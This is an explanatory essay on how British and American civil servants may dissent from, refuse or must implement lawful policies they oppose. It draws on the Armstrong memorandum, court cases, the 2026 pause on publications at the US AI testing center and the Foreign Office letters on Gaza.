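# Formal dissent by government officials and the duty to implement policies they oppose

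## What officials owe the governments they serve

Civil servants are the career employees who staff government departments and stay on when the government changes. Under the basic arrangement in both the United States and the United Kingdom, civil servants advise, elected leaders and their appointees decide, and civil servants then carry out the decision, even if they argued against it and still think it wrong. This duty to implement covers only lawful decisions. It also leaves room for formal dissent, which is an objection made through a route the government recognizes, such as a memorandum to senior managers or a complaint to a watchdog.

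Officials have used those routes, and others that governments forbid, to dissent over wars, spending and public health. Artificial intelligence raises a difficult version of this old question: what can officials do if they believe their government's lawful AI policy risks a catastrophe? The answer depends first on what they owe that government, and why.

### The British bargain

Britain's fullest statement of the duty is the Armstrong memorandum, a note of guidance issued in February 1985 by Sir Robert Armstrong, head of the Home Civil Service. Two weeks earlier, a jury had acquitted Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official who had sent an MP papers about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, attached the memorandum to a written answer in Parliament. The full text is in Hansard (1985), the parliamentary record.

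Armstrong argued that civil servants serve the Crown, which in practice means the government of the day, so the civil service has no constitutional role apart from that government. Officials owe the minister all the relevant information and honest advice, even when it is unwelcome. Once the minister has decided, they must carry out the decision "with precisely the same energy and good will" whether or not they agree with it. Officials breach their duty if they stall a decision merely because they disagree with it, withhold information, or give less than their best advice. Softening a warning to please a minister is therefore also a breach.

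Some people thought this left Parliament out. In 1986 the MP Austin Mitchell asked Thatcher to amend the memorandum to cover disagreements between a department's head and the prime minister, but she saw no need (Hansard, 1986). Four years later Tam Dalyell, the MP who had received Ponting's papers, asked about officials' wider obligations to "the Crown in Parliament". The minister replied that the civil service unions had reservations about a passage that followed Armstrong's account of officials' constitutional position (Hansard, 1990). The government did not give way on the principle. In the revised text, *The Armstrong Memorandum* (Home Civil Service, 1996), officials still answer to ministers and ministers answer to Parliament.

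Parliament put the arrangement into statute with the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Act requires the government to publish a code of conduct that obliges civil servants to serve the administration of the day, whatever its politics. The Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and is part of officials' terms of employment. Officials may not frustrate a policy by declining to act on a decision, but they may take a complaint about a breach of the Code as far as the independent Civil Service Commission.

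This understanding still holds. In May 2025 Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, the top officials at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), replied to staff who had written to the foreign secretary about Gaza. In their reply, FCDO's *Letter to the Foreign Secretary on Gaza*, they wrote that staff were free to hold critical views of government policy, but that the "bargain" was that staff would deliver it wholeheartedly, within the limits of the law and the Code.

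### The American version

American officials swear to support and defend the Constitution and to discharge the duties of their office faithfully. Although the oath does not mention the president, it does not license officials to resist a president whose policy they think dangerous, because the Constitution vests the executive power in the president and charges the president with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. For most purposes, then, officials keep the oath by following the lawful instructions of the president's appointees. But the oath weighs against following an instruction that conflicts with the Constitution or a statute. Congress creates agencies, sets their tasks and funds them, and a president cannot simply waive duties it has written into law.

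The merit system principles, which Congress enacted in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, also set out what the government owes its staff. Agencies should hire and promote on ability. They should protect employees from partisan coercion, and from reprisal for lawfully reporting lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees should act with integrity and concern for the public interest. The principles contain nothing like Armstrong's demand for good will, though an agency can discipline an employee who refuses a lawful order. How strong these protections are now depends on the job, because agencies can dismiss some career staff at will under Schedule Policy/Career, a job category in force since March 2026.

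### Why carry out a policy one opposes?

The democratic argument starts from the fact that voters can dismiss a government but not an official such as the deputy head of a testing laboratory. If the deputy head can stop a policy by not carrying it out, power has passed from people the public can remove to someone it cannot, probably without the public noticing. Accountability is also lost, because a minister whose officials quietly blocked a policy can truthfully tell Parliament that someone else caused the failure.

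A second strand concerns permanence. Sir William Armstrong, who led the civil service before Sir Robert Armstrong, saw a paradox in a body that permanently serves the state but also serves whichever administration holds power. *Permanent Civil Servants and temporary politicians* (Armstrong, 1970) held that this could work only on certain conditions, the first being that each administration regards itself as elected to look after the whole community. The 1985 memorandum set a matching condition for officials, requiring them to behave so that future ministers can trust them as well as present ones. If officials delayed policies for partisan reasons, the party they obstructed would have good reason to fill the service with loyalists, who are less likely to give ministers bad news.

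The hardest objection for an official worried about catastrophe to answer is that permission to obstruct would extend to other officials too. If an evaluator may stall a policy of light AI regulation because they are certain it is dangerous, a colleague who is just as certain that safety testing gives China the technological lead may stall the testing. Both are sincere, and both may be experts. Letting officials obstruct policies they are convinced are wrong gives the decision to whoever holds the post, and there is no reason to expect that person to be right more often than the minister.

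### Where the duty stops

The law is the firmest limit on the duty to implement policy. Armstrong wrote that nobody should require a civil servant to do anything unlawful, and the American oath implies the same limit. The next limit is honesty. Officials may have to shelve a report if their superiors decide to, but their duty does not extend to rewriting its findings or misleading a legislature about them.

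Armstrong also made a narrow exception for conscience. Officials could consider declining an instruction only if it directly contradicted a deeply held conviction on a fundamental issue, not because they would have struck a different political balance. They should then consult their superiors, if necessary up to the permanent head of the department. If that did not resolve the matter, they had to comply or resign, and they remained bound by confidentiality after resigning. The 1996 text no longer includes the demand to comply or resign, and refers such officials to departmental procedures. Robbins and Dyer nonetheless reached a similar conclusion to Armstrong's, treating resignation as the ultimate recourse for profound disagreement and "an honourable course".

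People disagree about whether grave harm further limits an official's duty to implement policy. The democratic case for that duty assumes that the public can find out what a government did and reverse it at the next election. The argument for the limit is that an election cannot undo a policy that leads to mass deaths or to AI systems that nobody can shut down. In "The Possibility of Administrative Ethics" (1985), the political theorist Dennis Thompson objected to the picture of a neutral official who may only obey or resign, partly because it obscures the forms of dissent in between.

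A grave-harm exception is hard to contain because almost everyone who feels strongly about a policy believes the exception applies to them. An official who invokes it mistakenly has overridden an elected government for nothing. The exception is most persuasive when the harm would be irreversible, the evidence is good and the leaders have not seen that evidence. Even then, the obvious first step is to show it to them, which officials can do without an exception.

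### Dissent and obstruction

Dissent means openly saying no, or "this is a mistake", to someone with the authority to reconsider, whereas obstruction means appearing to comply while failing to act. Suppose superiors order an official to stop publishing safety findings. The official could dissent by writing to them that outside researchers need the findings, asking for a reply, and stopping publication in the meantime. Deliberately leaving the order in an inbox for a month while three more reports go out would be obstruction.

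The second course tempts officials because it may do more for their cause in the short run, but it leaves the decision-maker with a false picture of what the department is doing. Nobody gets the chance to answer the objection, or to catch the error if the official has misjudged the danger. By contrast, a leader who overrules a written objection has taken responsibility for the risk, and a later inquiry can establish that they knew about it.

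### The US testing center in 2026

Staff at the US government's AI testing body received almost exactly that order in June 2026. The Commerce Department created the body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It evaluates the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before release.

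In April the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and dropped Burns within days. The accounts do not quite match. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The news outlet SAN, in *Third AI leader out in a year*, stated outright that the Anthropic connection was the reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else, and that an official would say only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the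 Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The June order required CAISI to pause public reports on its model evaluations while the administration put a new executive order on AI into effect, but testing inside government was to continue. It came amid concern that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the June order. Republican senator Budd (2026), a member of the president's own party, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible.

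Fall resigned in July, after three months. Nobody gave a public reason, and a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Calling the resignation a protest would be guesswork. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director.

On September 29, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross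 and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In early November the center still had no permanent director and was still not publishing, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

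A president may decide who reports to whom, so officials still have a duty to implement policies they oppose, but their route for dissent changes. Under the October plan, a senior evaluator who objected to the publication ban would have to take that objection to one of the people who imposed it.

Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's staff work under the Civil Service Code, and its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that the American center receives.

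### Why AI is a hard case

The policies that worry officials are usually lawful. American oversight of advanced AI, for example, is largely voluntary. Under the June executive order, companies may give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release, and ABC News reported that in September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". A government breaks no law by choosing not to regulate, so an official who objects to that choice cannot rely on the firmest limit on the duty to implement, which is that the policy must be lawful.

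The evidence is often secret as well. Budd's letter describes a classified process, set up by the same executive order, for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Much of the remaining evidence is commercially confidential. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An official who finds something alarming in such a model cannot show it to outsiders without breaching confidentiality, and outsiders who have not seen it have little basis for judging whether the alarm is justified.

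Even people with full access may interpret what they see differently. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at about 5 percent, while more than a third put it at 10 percent or higher. People also disagree about which course is dangerous. Budd argued that CAISI's published work on security flaws in Chinese models helps businesses avoid unsafe products. The June order arose from a fear that advanced models would help attackers. An evaluator who objects to secrecy because of AI's dangers may therefore be objecting to a policy that superiors adopted for the same reason.

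## Telling an unlawful instruction from an unwise one

An official who objects to an instruction first needs to work out whether carrying it out would break the law, because their legal protection depends mostly on the answer. American law protects most federal employees who refuse an unlawful order, and British officials must refuse a clearly unlawful one. Neither rule covers a lawful policy that the official thinks is dangerous. US law can protect an official who reports that such a policy poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but the official must still carry it out.

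### The American right to refuse

Until 1989, federal employees had no right to refuse an order they believed was illegal. The principle was "comply, then grieve", which meant obeying the order and challenging it afterwards. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made an exception, now at 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), which barred managers from punishing an employee for refusing an order "that would require the individual to violate a law". Punishment includes dismissal, a transfer, a bad performance rating, a cut in pay or a significant change in duties.

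The courts considered the meaning of "a law" in the case of Timothy Rainey, a State Department officer who oversaw a contract for a military training program in Africa. In 2013 Rainey's supervisor ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused because he believed this would breach the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, and the supervisor took away his contract duties. Rainey complained to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates retaliation against federal employees. The OSC closed the case without granting relief, so he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the tribunal for federal employment disputes, and lost.

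In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit upheld the board's decision on appeal without deciding whether Rainey was right about the regulation. The judges held that "a law" meant a statute, so refusing to break a regulation was not protected. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" a few lines earlier in the same paragraph, and the judges inferred that the shorter phrase meant something narrower. The Supreme Court had reasoned the same way about a neighboring provision in 2015. The judges conceded that Rainey's policy arguments had some force and noted that Congress could change the text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2016 (*Rainey v. Merit Sys. Prot. Bd*, 2016).

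Congress soon took up the invitation with the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), which passed the House on May 1 and the Senate on May 25, and became law on June 14. It inserted the words "rule, or regulation" after "law". The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's report on the bill, also titled *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), presented the change as clarifying what Congress had always meant. The Federal Circuit had thought it more likely that Congress chose narrow words in 1989 because managers' groups objected to letting staff pick which orders to follow. Federal Times' *do you have to obey now grieve later* (2019) explained that an employee can now refuse an order that would breach a regulation and claim protection from punishment.

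The provision has gaps that matter to an official working on AI. It protects only people whose orders would require them to break the law themselves, so an evaluator cannot refuse ordinary work because the agency is acting illegally elsewhere. It probably does not cover orders to break internal guidelines, since Congress added only rules and regulations. The law also excludes whole agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and jobs that the government has classed as policy-making. Staff in Schedule Policy/Career cannot take a retaliation complaint to the OSC.

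The neighboring provision on disclosures protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting wrongdoing, even if they are mistaken. The provision on refusing orders also lacks the words "reasonably believes", and an official would be unwise to count on a tribunal reading them in.

### Refusing first and being found wrong

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform noted that employees have rarely used the provision. The ordinary rule in federal workplaces is still to obey and object later. FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, explains that a refusal may harm the agency's mission and that the employee may be mistaken.

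In 2005 Kenneth Pedeleose, an engineer at the Defense Contract Management Agency, told a colleague that managers planned to fire her, and she applied to retire. The site's commander ordered an inquiry into the rumors. Pedeleose doubted the investigator's credentials and refused to answer her questions, even after he saw her letter of appointment and received a written order to cooperate. The agency suspended him for 30 days.

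The MSPB first sided with Pedeleose in a split decision, then reversed itself. According to a law firm's note, *obey now grieve later rule*, the board decided that the exception it had made was so broad that it would defeat the rule. The Federal Circuit's *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* (2009) upheld the suspension. The judges wrote that Pedeleose had "nothing more than an unsupported subjective belief" that the inquiry was illegal, and that he had not let the investigator ask a single substantive question. The Pentagon's inspector general had also told him to comply. The court applied the general law of insubordination rather than the 1989 exception, so the decision does not settle how much certainty the exception requires. It does show the usual course of events, in which the employee is punished at once and then waits, here about four years, to learn whether the refusal was justified.

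It is safer for the official to write to the manager, name the statute or regulation the instruction may violate, and then ask the agency's lawyers for a written opinion before the deadline. If the lawyers confirm the problem, the manager will probably withdraw the instruction. If they disagree, the official at least knows what the other side is likely to argue before a tribunal.

Obeying an order first and challenging it later works badly when nobody can undo the result. In 1987 the Senior Executives Association, which represents top federal managers, told Congress that employees should do this "with the exception of life-threatening situations". Congress did not write that exception into the provision. An official who thinks a lawful AI deployment could kill people therefore cannot rely on the right to refuse.

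### How the armed forces draw the line

Soldiers face higher stakes because they can go to prison for wrongly obeying an order or wrongly disobeying one. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, service members should presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. The presumption doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defense, unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. An order to shoot prisoners is the standard example of an order that such a person would know is unlawful. Lawyers call these orders "manifestly unlawful", meaning that a soldier should be able to recognize them without a legal opinion.

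The civilian rule formally covers more orders than the military one, including those that breach an obscure procurement regulation. In practice, though, a civilian who refuses an order is safest when it is about as clearly illegal as the military rule requires.

That rule became a national argument on November 18, 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, released a video addressed to the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* lists them as Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Maggie Goodlander, Chris Deluzio and Chrissy Houlahan. "You can refuse illegal orders," said Kelly, a retired Navy captain. The administration was then deploying the National Guard in American cities and killing people on boats it accused of smuggling drugs.

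Kelly's sentence stated the law correctly, but the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to what he took it to imply. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly, accusing him of describing lawful operations as illegal and counseling troops to refuse orders, and began proceedings that could cut Kelly's retired rank and pension. In *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted these actions in February, finding that Kelly was likely to win on free-speech grounds. Leon wrote that no court had ever applied the limits on serving troops' speech to retired troops. He did not have to decide whether any particular order was illegal.

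The government appealed within two weeks, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly* describes the May 7 hearing, at which Judge Cornelia Pillard remarked that nobody in the video told troops to disobey *lawful* orders. The government's lawyer replied that the judges had to consider the video together with Kelly's other statements. Two of the three judges seemed to favor Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The dispute was still going on November 12, when *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* (Murray, 2026) reported that the House had shelved a Republican-led attempt to impeach Hegseth over allegations that included retaliation against Kelly.

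### Britain: legal risk and clear breach

The best British guide to this distinction comes from a dispute over deporting asylum seekers to Rwanda. When someone challenges a removal, the European Court of Human Rights can issue an interim measure, which asks the government to wait until the case is over. Parliament passed an act in April 2024 under which only a minister decides whether the United Kingdom complies with such a measure in Rwanda cases. The Cabinet Office then issued guidance in which it told civil servants that they had to carry out the removal if a minister chose to ignore a measure.

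The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, went to the High Court. It argued that the Civil Service Code's requirement to "comply with the law" includes international law, so officials told to ignore an interim measure would have to refuse (FDA, 2024). Until 2006 the Code had mentioned international law expressly, and the government had assured the unions that dropping the words changed nothing. The government replied that treaties are not part of British domestic law unless Parliament makes them so, and that ministers alone decide whether to honor them, a decision officials would in effect be making themselves if they could refuse.

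The union lost, although the judge accepted much of its argument. Chamberlain (2024), in *FDA, R (on the application of) v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, found that ignoring an interim measure would clearly violate international law, a point the government had tried to leave in doubt. He also agreed that "the law" in the Code normally includes international law. But he reasoned that Parliament had given the minister the choice of whether to comply, and must have intended that choice to have effect. The union's barrister had conceded that officials would have to obey a statute that *required* a breach of a treaty, and Chamberlain saw no real difference where a statute *permitted* one.

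The most widely applicable part of the judgment concerns domestic law. If government lawyers advise that an action might be unlawful, the minister may take the risk, and officials must carry out the decision. But if an instruction is clearly contrary to domestic law, the minister may not give it and officials must refuse. The government accepted this for instructions to breach a British court's order, for which officials could be personally liable. Chamberlain extended it to other clearly unlawful instructions, even when the official faces no personal liability.

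An official who believes an instruction would put them in clear breach of the law should report it to a senior officer, who should consult the department's legal adviser if necessary. In an emergency, the official should carry out an instruction that is not clearly unlawful, then immediately record their dissent in writing. Under the current Code, an official who still cannot carry out a lawful instruction after using the complaints procedure must resign.

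The ruling came on July 5, 2024, the day after Labour won a general election. Labour had indicated that it would abandon the removals, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union loses High Court battle over Rwanda scheme and Civil Service Code*, and officials never had to act on the guidance as a result. *High Court rejects civil service union's Rwanda scheme challenge* (Dunton, 2024) reports that the union said the judgment gave useful clarity. For an official worried about AI, the ruling means that a treaty commitment on AI safety would rarely justify refusing an instruction that domestic law allows.

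### Two Justice Department cases

Courts can state these rules neatly because they decide cases after the facts have been established. In two disputes at the US Justice Department in 2025, officials had to decide while people still disagreed about the facts.

On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop bribery and related charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove had not assessed the evidence. He said the case interfered with Adams's re-election campaign and his ability to help enforce immigration law. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, wrote to the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that Adams's lawyers had proposed what amounted to a quid pro quo, and that she could not in good faith ask a judge to dismiss the case. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider.

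Bove accepted the resignation the next day. The department said that Sassoon had been insubordinate and that a prosecutor had no discretion to interpret the Constitution in a way that conflicted with the policies of an elected president. Bove and Adams's lawyers denied any bargain. Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges in April because a court cannot make the government prosecute. But he made the dismissal permanent so that the administration could not hold the charges over Adams, and he wrote that everything about the matter "smacks of a bargain".

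Prosecutors have wide discretion to drop cases, so an order to drop one is usually lawful. Sassoon's objection depended on what the administration was getting in return. She never tested the legal right to refuse, because she resigned.

Erez Reuveni had been a career lawyer at the Justice Department for about 15 years when he defended the government in a case over Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The government had deported Abrego Garcia to El Salvador despite an immigration judge's order against sending him there. On April 4, 2025, Reuveni told the court that the deportation had been a mistake. The department put him on leave the next day and fired him a week later. Attorney General Pam Bondi justified this by saying that government lawyers must argue zealously for the United States or face consequences.

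In June Reuveni sent a disclosure to members of Congress, the department's inspector general and the OSC. He alleged that he had refused to sign a brief calling Abrego Garcia a gang member and terrorist, because he believed the claim lacked support. He also alleged that Bove had told staff in March they might have to ignore court orders blocking deportations, and had used an obscenity about the courts. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, called the account false and said nobody at the March meeting had suggested disobeying a court. Bove told senators he had never advised a department lawyer to violate a court order. The Senate confirmed Bove as an appeals judge in July.

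If Reuveni's account is right, the instructions were unlawful, since lawyers may not knowingly mislead a judge and officials may not defy a court order. The department denied that anyone had given such instructions, but did not argue that they would have been lawful. A dated note or an email asking the manager to confirm the order would help an official in that position more than a good legal argument.

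### Four AI instructions

Suppose a manager tells an evaluator to change a model's test score so that a dangerous capability appears to be absent. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction is a crime, and the order would require the evaluator personally to commit it. The right to refuse was written for such orders. In Britain, the instruction would breach the Code's requirement of honesty, and the official should refuse to enter the false figure. A manager is more likely to ask for a change of wording. An instruction to call a 60 percent success rate "moderate" may be unwise, but it is much harder to call unlawful if the figure stays in the report.

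An instruction to stop publishing evaluations, like the one CAISI received in June 2026, is normally lawful but may be unwise. Agencies publish much of their technical work by choice and can choose to stop. The legal position changes if a statute requires a public report or a court has ordered the documents released. It also changes if the manager wants the results destroyed, because both countries have laws on preserving government records. Otherwise, the evaluator has no legal ground to refuse.

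When an official is told to deploy an AI system without a review that statute requires, the dispute will usually be about whether the statute applies. US agencies, for example, must assess the privacy effects of new technology that collects information about identifiable people. A manager might argue that an assessment from two years ago covers the new system, or that the system is only an update. If the agency's lawyers reasonably agree, an American official who refuses is relying on a tribunal to disagree, and a British official must go ahead because ministers are allowed to take legal risks. If everyone accepts that the law requires a review and that nobody has done one, an American official can refuse and a British official must. The source of the requirement also matters, because the American protection for refusing may not apply if the requirement appears only in a White House memorandum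 or an agency handbook.

Repealing a testing requirement is lawful if the body with the authority to repeal it follows the required procedure. Congress or Parliament can repeal a statute, and an official asked to draft the bill has no legal ground to refuse, however dangerous the repeal seems. A US agency can usually repeal its own regulation after publishing the proposal, taking public comments and giving reasons. Critics may sue, arguing that the agency's reasons were poor, but the risk of losing in court does not make drafting the repeal unlawful. An official who obeyed an instruction to stop testing before the repeal took effect would be breaking the law, because the requirement would still be in force.

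## Raising an objection inside the UK civil service

A British official with no legal ground to refuse an instruction can still try to change the decision behind it. Ideally the objection reaches the minister as part of ordinary advice. If that fails, the official can go to advisers outside the management chain, then to the permanent secretary (the department's top official), and in some cases to the independent Civil Service Commission. Permanent secretaries also have their own power to make a minister order disputed spending in writing.

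### Advice to the minister

Officials put most decisions to a minister in a submission, a short paper that sets out the problem, the options, the risks and a recommendation. The minister's private office then sends back the decision. An objection is most useful before officials send the submission, while it can still affect which options the minister sees.

Officials who object to a policy seldom write to the minister directly. An evaluator's warning about an AI model might pass through four or five layers of managers, who must also consider cost, timing and what other departments want. In their 2025 letter to FCDO staff, Robbins and Dyer acknowledged that advice to ministers balances several perspectives. This is necessary because no minister could read every specialist's view in full. But a warning can weaken on the way up, so that "the model gave usable instructions in 12 of 20 trials"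 reaches the minister as "some residual misuse risk".

The UK government's *The Civil Service code* (2015) requires officials to base advice on the evidence, take due account of expert opinion and keep accurate records, and it forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. A director may recommend against new controls on AI despite the evaluator's result, but may not leave the result out because it weakens the case for that recommendation.

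An official who expects to lose the argument should put the objection in an email that gives the evidence, the harm they fear and the action they recommend, and ask the manager to attach it to the submission. The manager can refuse, and the official has no right to see the version the minister reads. Even if the manager refuses, the email puts the warning in the department's records, where a later inquiry could find it. The public may not see it for years, because freedom of information law lets departments withhold policy advice when the public interest favors secrecy.

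### Going around a manager

Every department appoints nominated officers to advise staff on the Code. An official who would find it difficult to approach their own managers can go to a nominated officer instead. The department must consider the concern of anyone who believes they are being required to breach the Code, and must make sure they do not suffer for raising it.

The FCDO also has staff counsellors, who listen in confidence to people with ethical or legal worries about policy. A counsellor can help someone decide what to do next, which is useful when the subject is too sensitive to discuss at home. Neither a counsellor nor a nominated officer can change the policy.

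Staff at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office can ultimately take a concern under the Civil Service Code to the department's permanent secretaries, Robbins and Dyer, and other departments have similar multi-stage procedures. Permanent secretaries see their ministers often and can raise a danger in private, before anyone has to defend a position in public. But they are also responsible for delivering the policy, so they may not welcome the objection.

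Many officials do not know how to use these routes. The Civil Service Commission (2025) reported that in the 2024 staff survey, 92 percent of civil servants said they understood the Code, but only 70 percent said they knew how to raise a concern under it. The share confident that their organization would investigate a concern properly fell from 76 to 72 percent in a year.

### Appealing to the Commission

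An official who is dissatisfied with the department's answer can appeal to the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's *Civil Service Code Complaints Submission Form* (2025) requires a copy of the department's final decision and an account of the complaint, in no more than 700 words, that identifies where the breach of the Code occurred. The Commission may reveal the official's identity to the department. It will not hear a complaint that is also before a court or employment tribunal. It promises to respond within 20 working days.

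The Civil Service Commission (2026) told a Whitehall conference in July 2026 that it can hear a complaint only from a civil servant who has reason to believe that they are being required to breach the Code, or that another civil servant is breaching it. The conduct must also have a public interest dimension, meaning that it concerns officials' duties to the public rather than their relations with one another. Whistleblowing law does not protect disclosures to the Commission, so an official who wants that protection has to take the disclosure elsewhere.

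Disagreement with policy is outside the Civil Service Commission's remit. An older version of its *Code* page excluded "disagreements about the merits of policy", and the current form excludes "departmental policy issues". The Commission would therefore turn away an official who complained that the government was wrong to leave advanced AI unregulated. It could probably consider a complaint that a director had removed a dangerous test result from the advice on which ministers based that choice, because misleading a minister breaches the Code whatever the policy. An official with a safety concern should look hard for a breach of the Code, though often there won't be one, because ministers can receive accurate advice and still choose the riskier course.

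Few of the complaints made to the Civil Service Commission under the civil service code fall within its remit. Markson (2024), in *Just 2.5% of civil service code appeals made last year were valid*, reported that three of the 120 complaints it received in 2023–24 did. The Commission received 150 in 2024–25 and judged all of them out of scope. Most came from people who were not civil servants or who were complaining about bullying and other personnel matters. The Commission's *Outcome of Code Complaints 2024-2025* (2025) lists one complaint from the culture department about the integrity and impartiality of the civil service, which the Commission sent back to the department.

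*Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, by the Commission's chief executive (Owen, 2025), gives the most recent yearly figures. Between January and November 2025, the Commission dealt with 196 out-of-scope complaints and investigated none under the Code. It had investigated none in 2024 either, so it upheld none in nearly two years. In August 2026, the Commission began publishing monthly data on how long its cases take (Civil Service Commission, 2026).

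These numbers mean that an official considering an appeal to the Commission has almost no recent cases to learn from. They are not evidence that the Commission rejects good complaints about dangerous policies, since few people seem to bring it any.

Even a successful complaint would have limited effect. The Commission can require a department to hand over information, publish its findings and recommend a remedy, but it cannot discipline anyone or overturn a decision. The Institute for Government's *Civil Service Code*, a guide by a London think tank, explains that the protection is weakest when a minister gave the instruction, because ministers ultimately manage the civil service. In September 2020 some officials faced having to work on the Internal Market Bill, which threatened to break the Brexit treaty with the European Union. Sir Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told them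 that this would not breach the Code, because the government's law officers had deemed the bill legal.

### The Foreign Office letters on Gaza

The most thoroughly documented recent test of these routes is the dispute inside the FCDO over Israel's war in Gaza, which began soon after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *Foreign Office Bosses Have a Suggestion for Staff With Gaza Conscience* (Brown, 2025) reports that the department's leaders responded to staff unease by organizing three "challenge boards", including one on Gaza, at which 15 to 20 knowledgeable officials criticized the policy. The department recorded their views anonymously, with no clear outcome. It also held about five "listening circles" with senior managers. At one meeting with the department's political director, staff were reportedly forbidden to take notes.

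Staff also wrote letters. In July 2024, three weeks after Labour won the general election, 170 officials wrote to the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, with five recommendations:

- carry out the judgments of the International Court of Justice;
- use every available lever to stop Israel breaking international law, including a complete halt to arms sales;
- review the department's approach to the conflict;
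- publish the government's legal advice on supplying weapons;
- give staff a better way to challenge decisions.

They received no reply. That September, Lammy suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licenses to Israel, citing a clear risk that the weapons could be used in serious violations of international law. The suspension partly met one recommendation, but it did not cover F-35 fighter jet parts that reached Israel through the international program that builds the jets.

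On May 16, 2025, 310 officials in London and at posts overseas wrote to Lammy again. According to the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*, it was at least the fourth such letter to ministers or managers since late 2023. The officials welcomed some of the government's steps, but argued that Israel's disregard for international law had become plainer since their last letter. They pointed out that in March Israeli forces had killed 15 aid workers and Israel had stopped all aid from entering Gaza. They also objected to continuing weapons exports and to a visit to London by Israel's foreign minister. They asked Lammy to reconsider the five recommendations. They also alleged that managers had tried to screen out even the most popular questions about Gaza at staff meetings.

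Robbins and Dyer, not Lammy, answered the letter on May 29. They listed the options for staff who were uncomfortable with policy. Officials could advise ministers through their managers, or ask for different duties if the policy caused them personal or family difficulty. They could also see a staff counsellor, or raise a breach of the Code and appeal to the Commission. Anyone who disagreed profoundly could resign. Robbins and Dyer defended the department's challenge board and listening sessions, but did not respond to the five recommendations or to the allegation about screened questions.

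One signatory told the BBC that colleagues reacted with "outrage" and felt the department was removing what room they had for challenge. A former official thought the reply gave the government "plausible deniability" over breaches of international law. Fran Heathcote, leader of the Public and Commercial Services union, called it "hopelessly inadequate" and argued that the Code obliges civil servants to follow international law. A former senior diplomat told Brown that the staff deserved a reasoned answer from the foreign secretary. Amnesty International UK's *Foreign office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree on Gaza* criticized the reply as chilling.

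The department maintained that civil servants deliver the policies of the government of the day and that it had systems for raising concerns. A commentary in UnHerd agreed with the principle and argued that staff who would not deliver Labour's foreign policy should resign en masse. Robbins and Dyer had a strong constitutional basis for their position, since the Armstrong memorandum had set out much the same one 40 years earlier.

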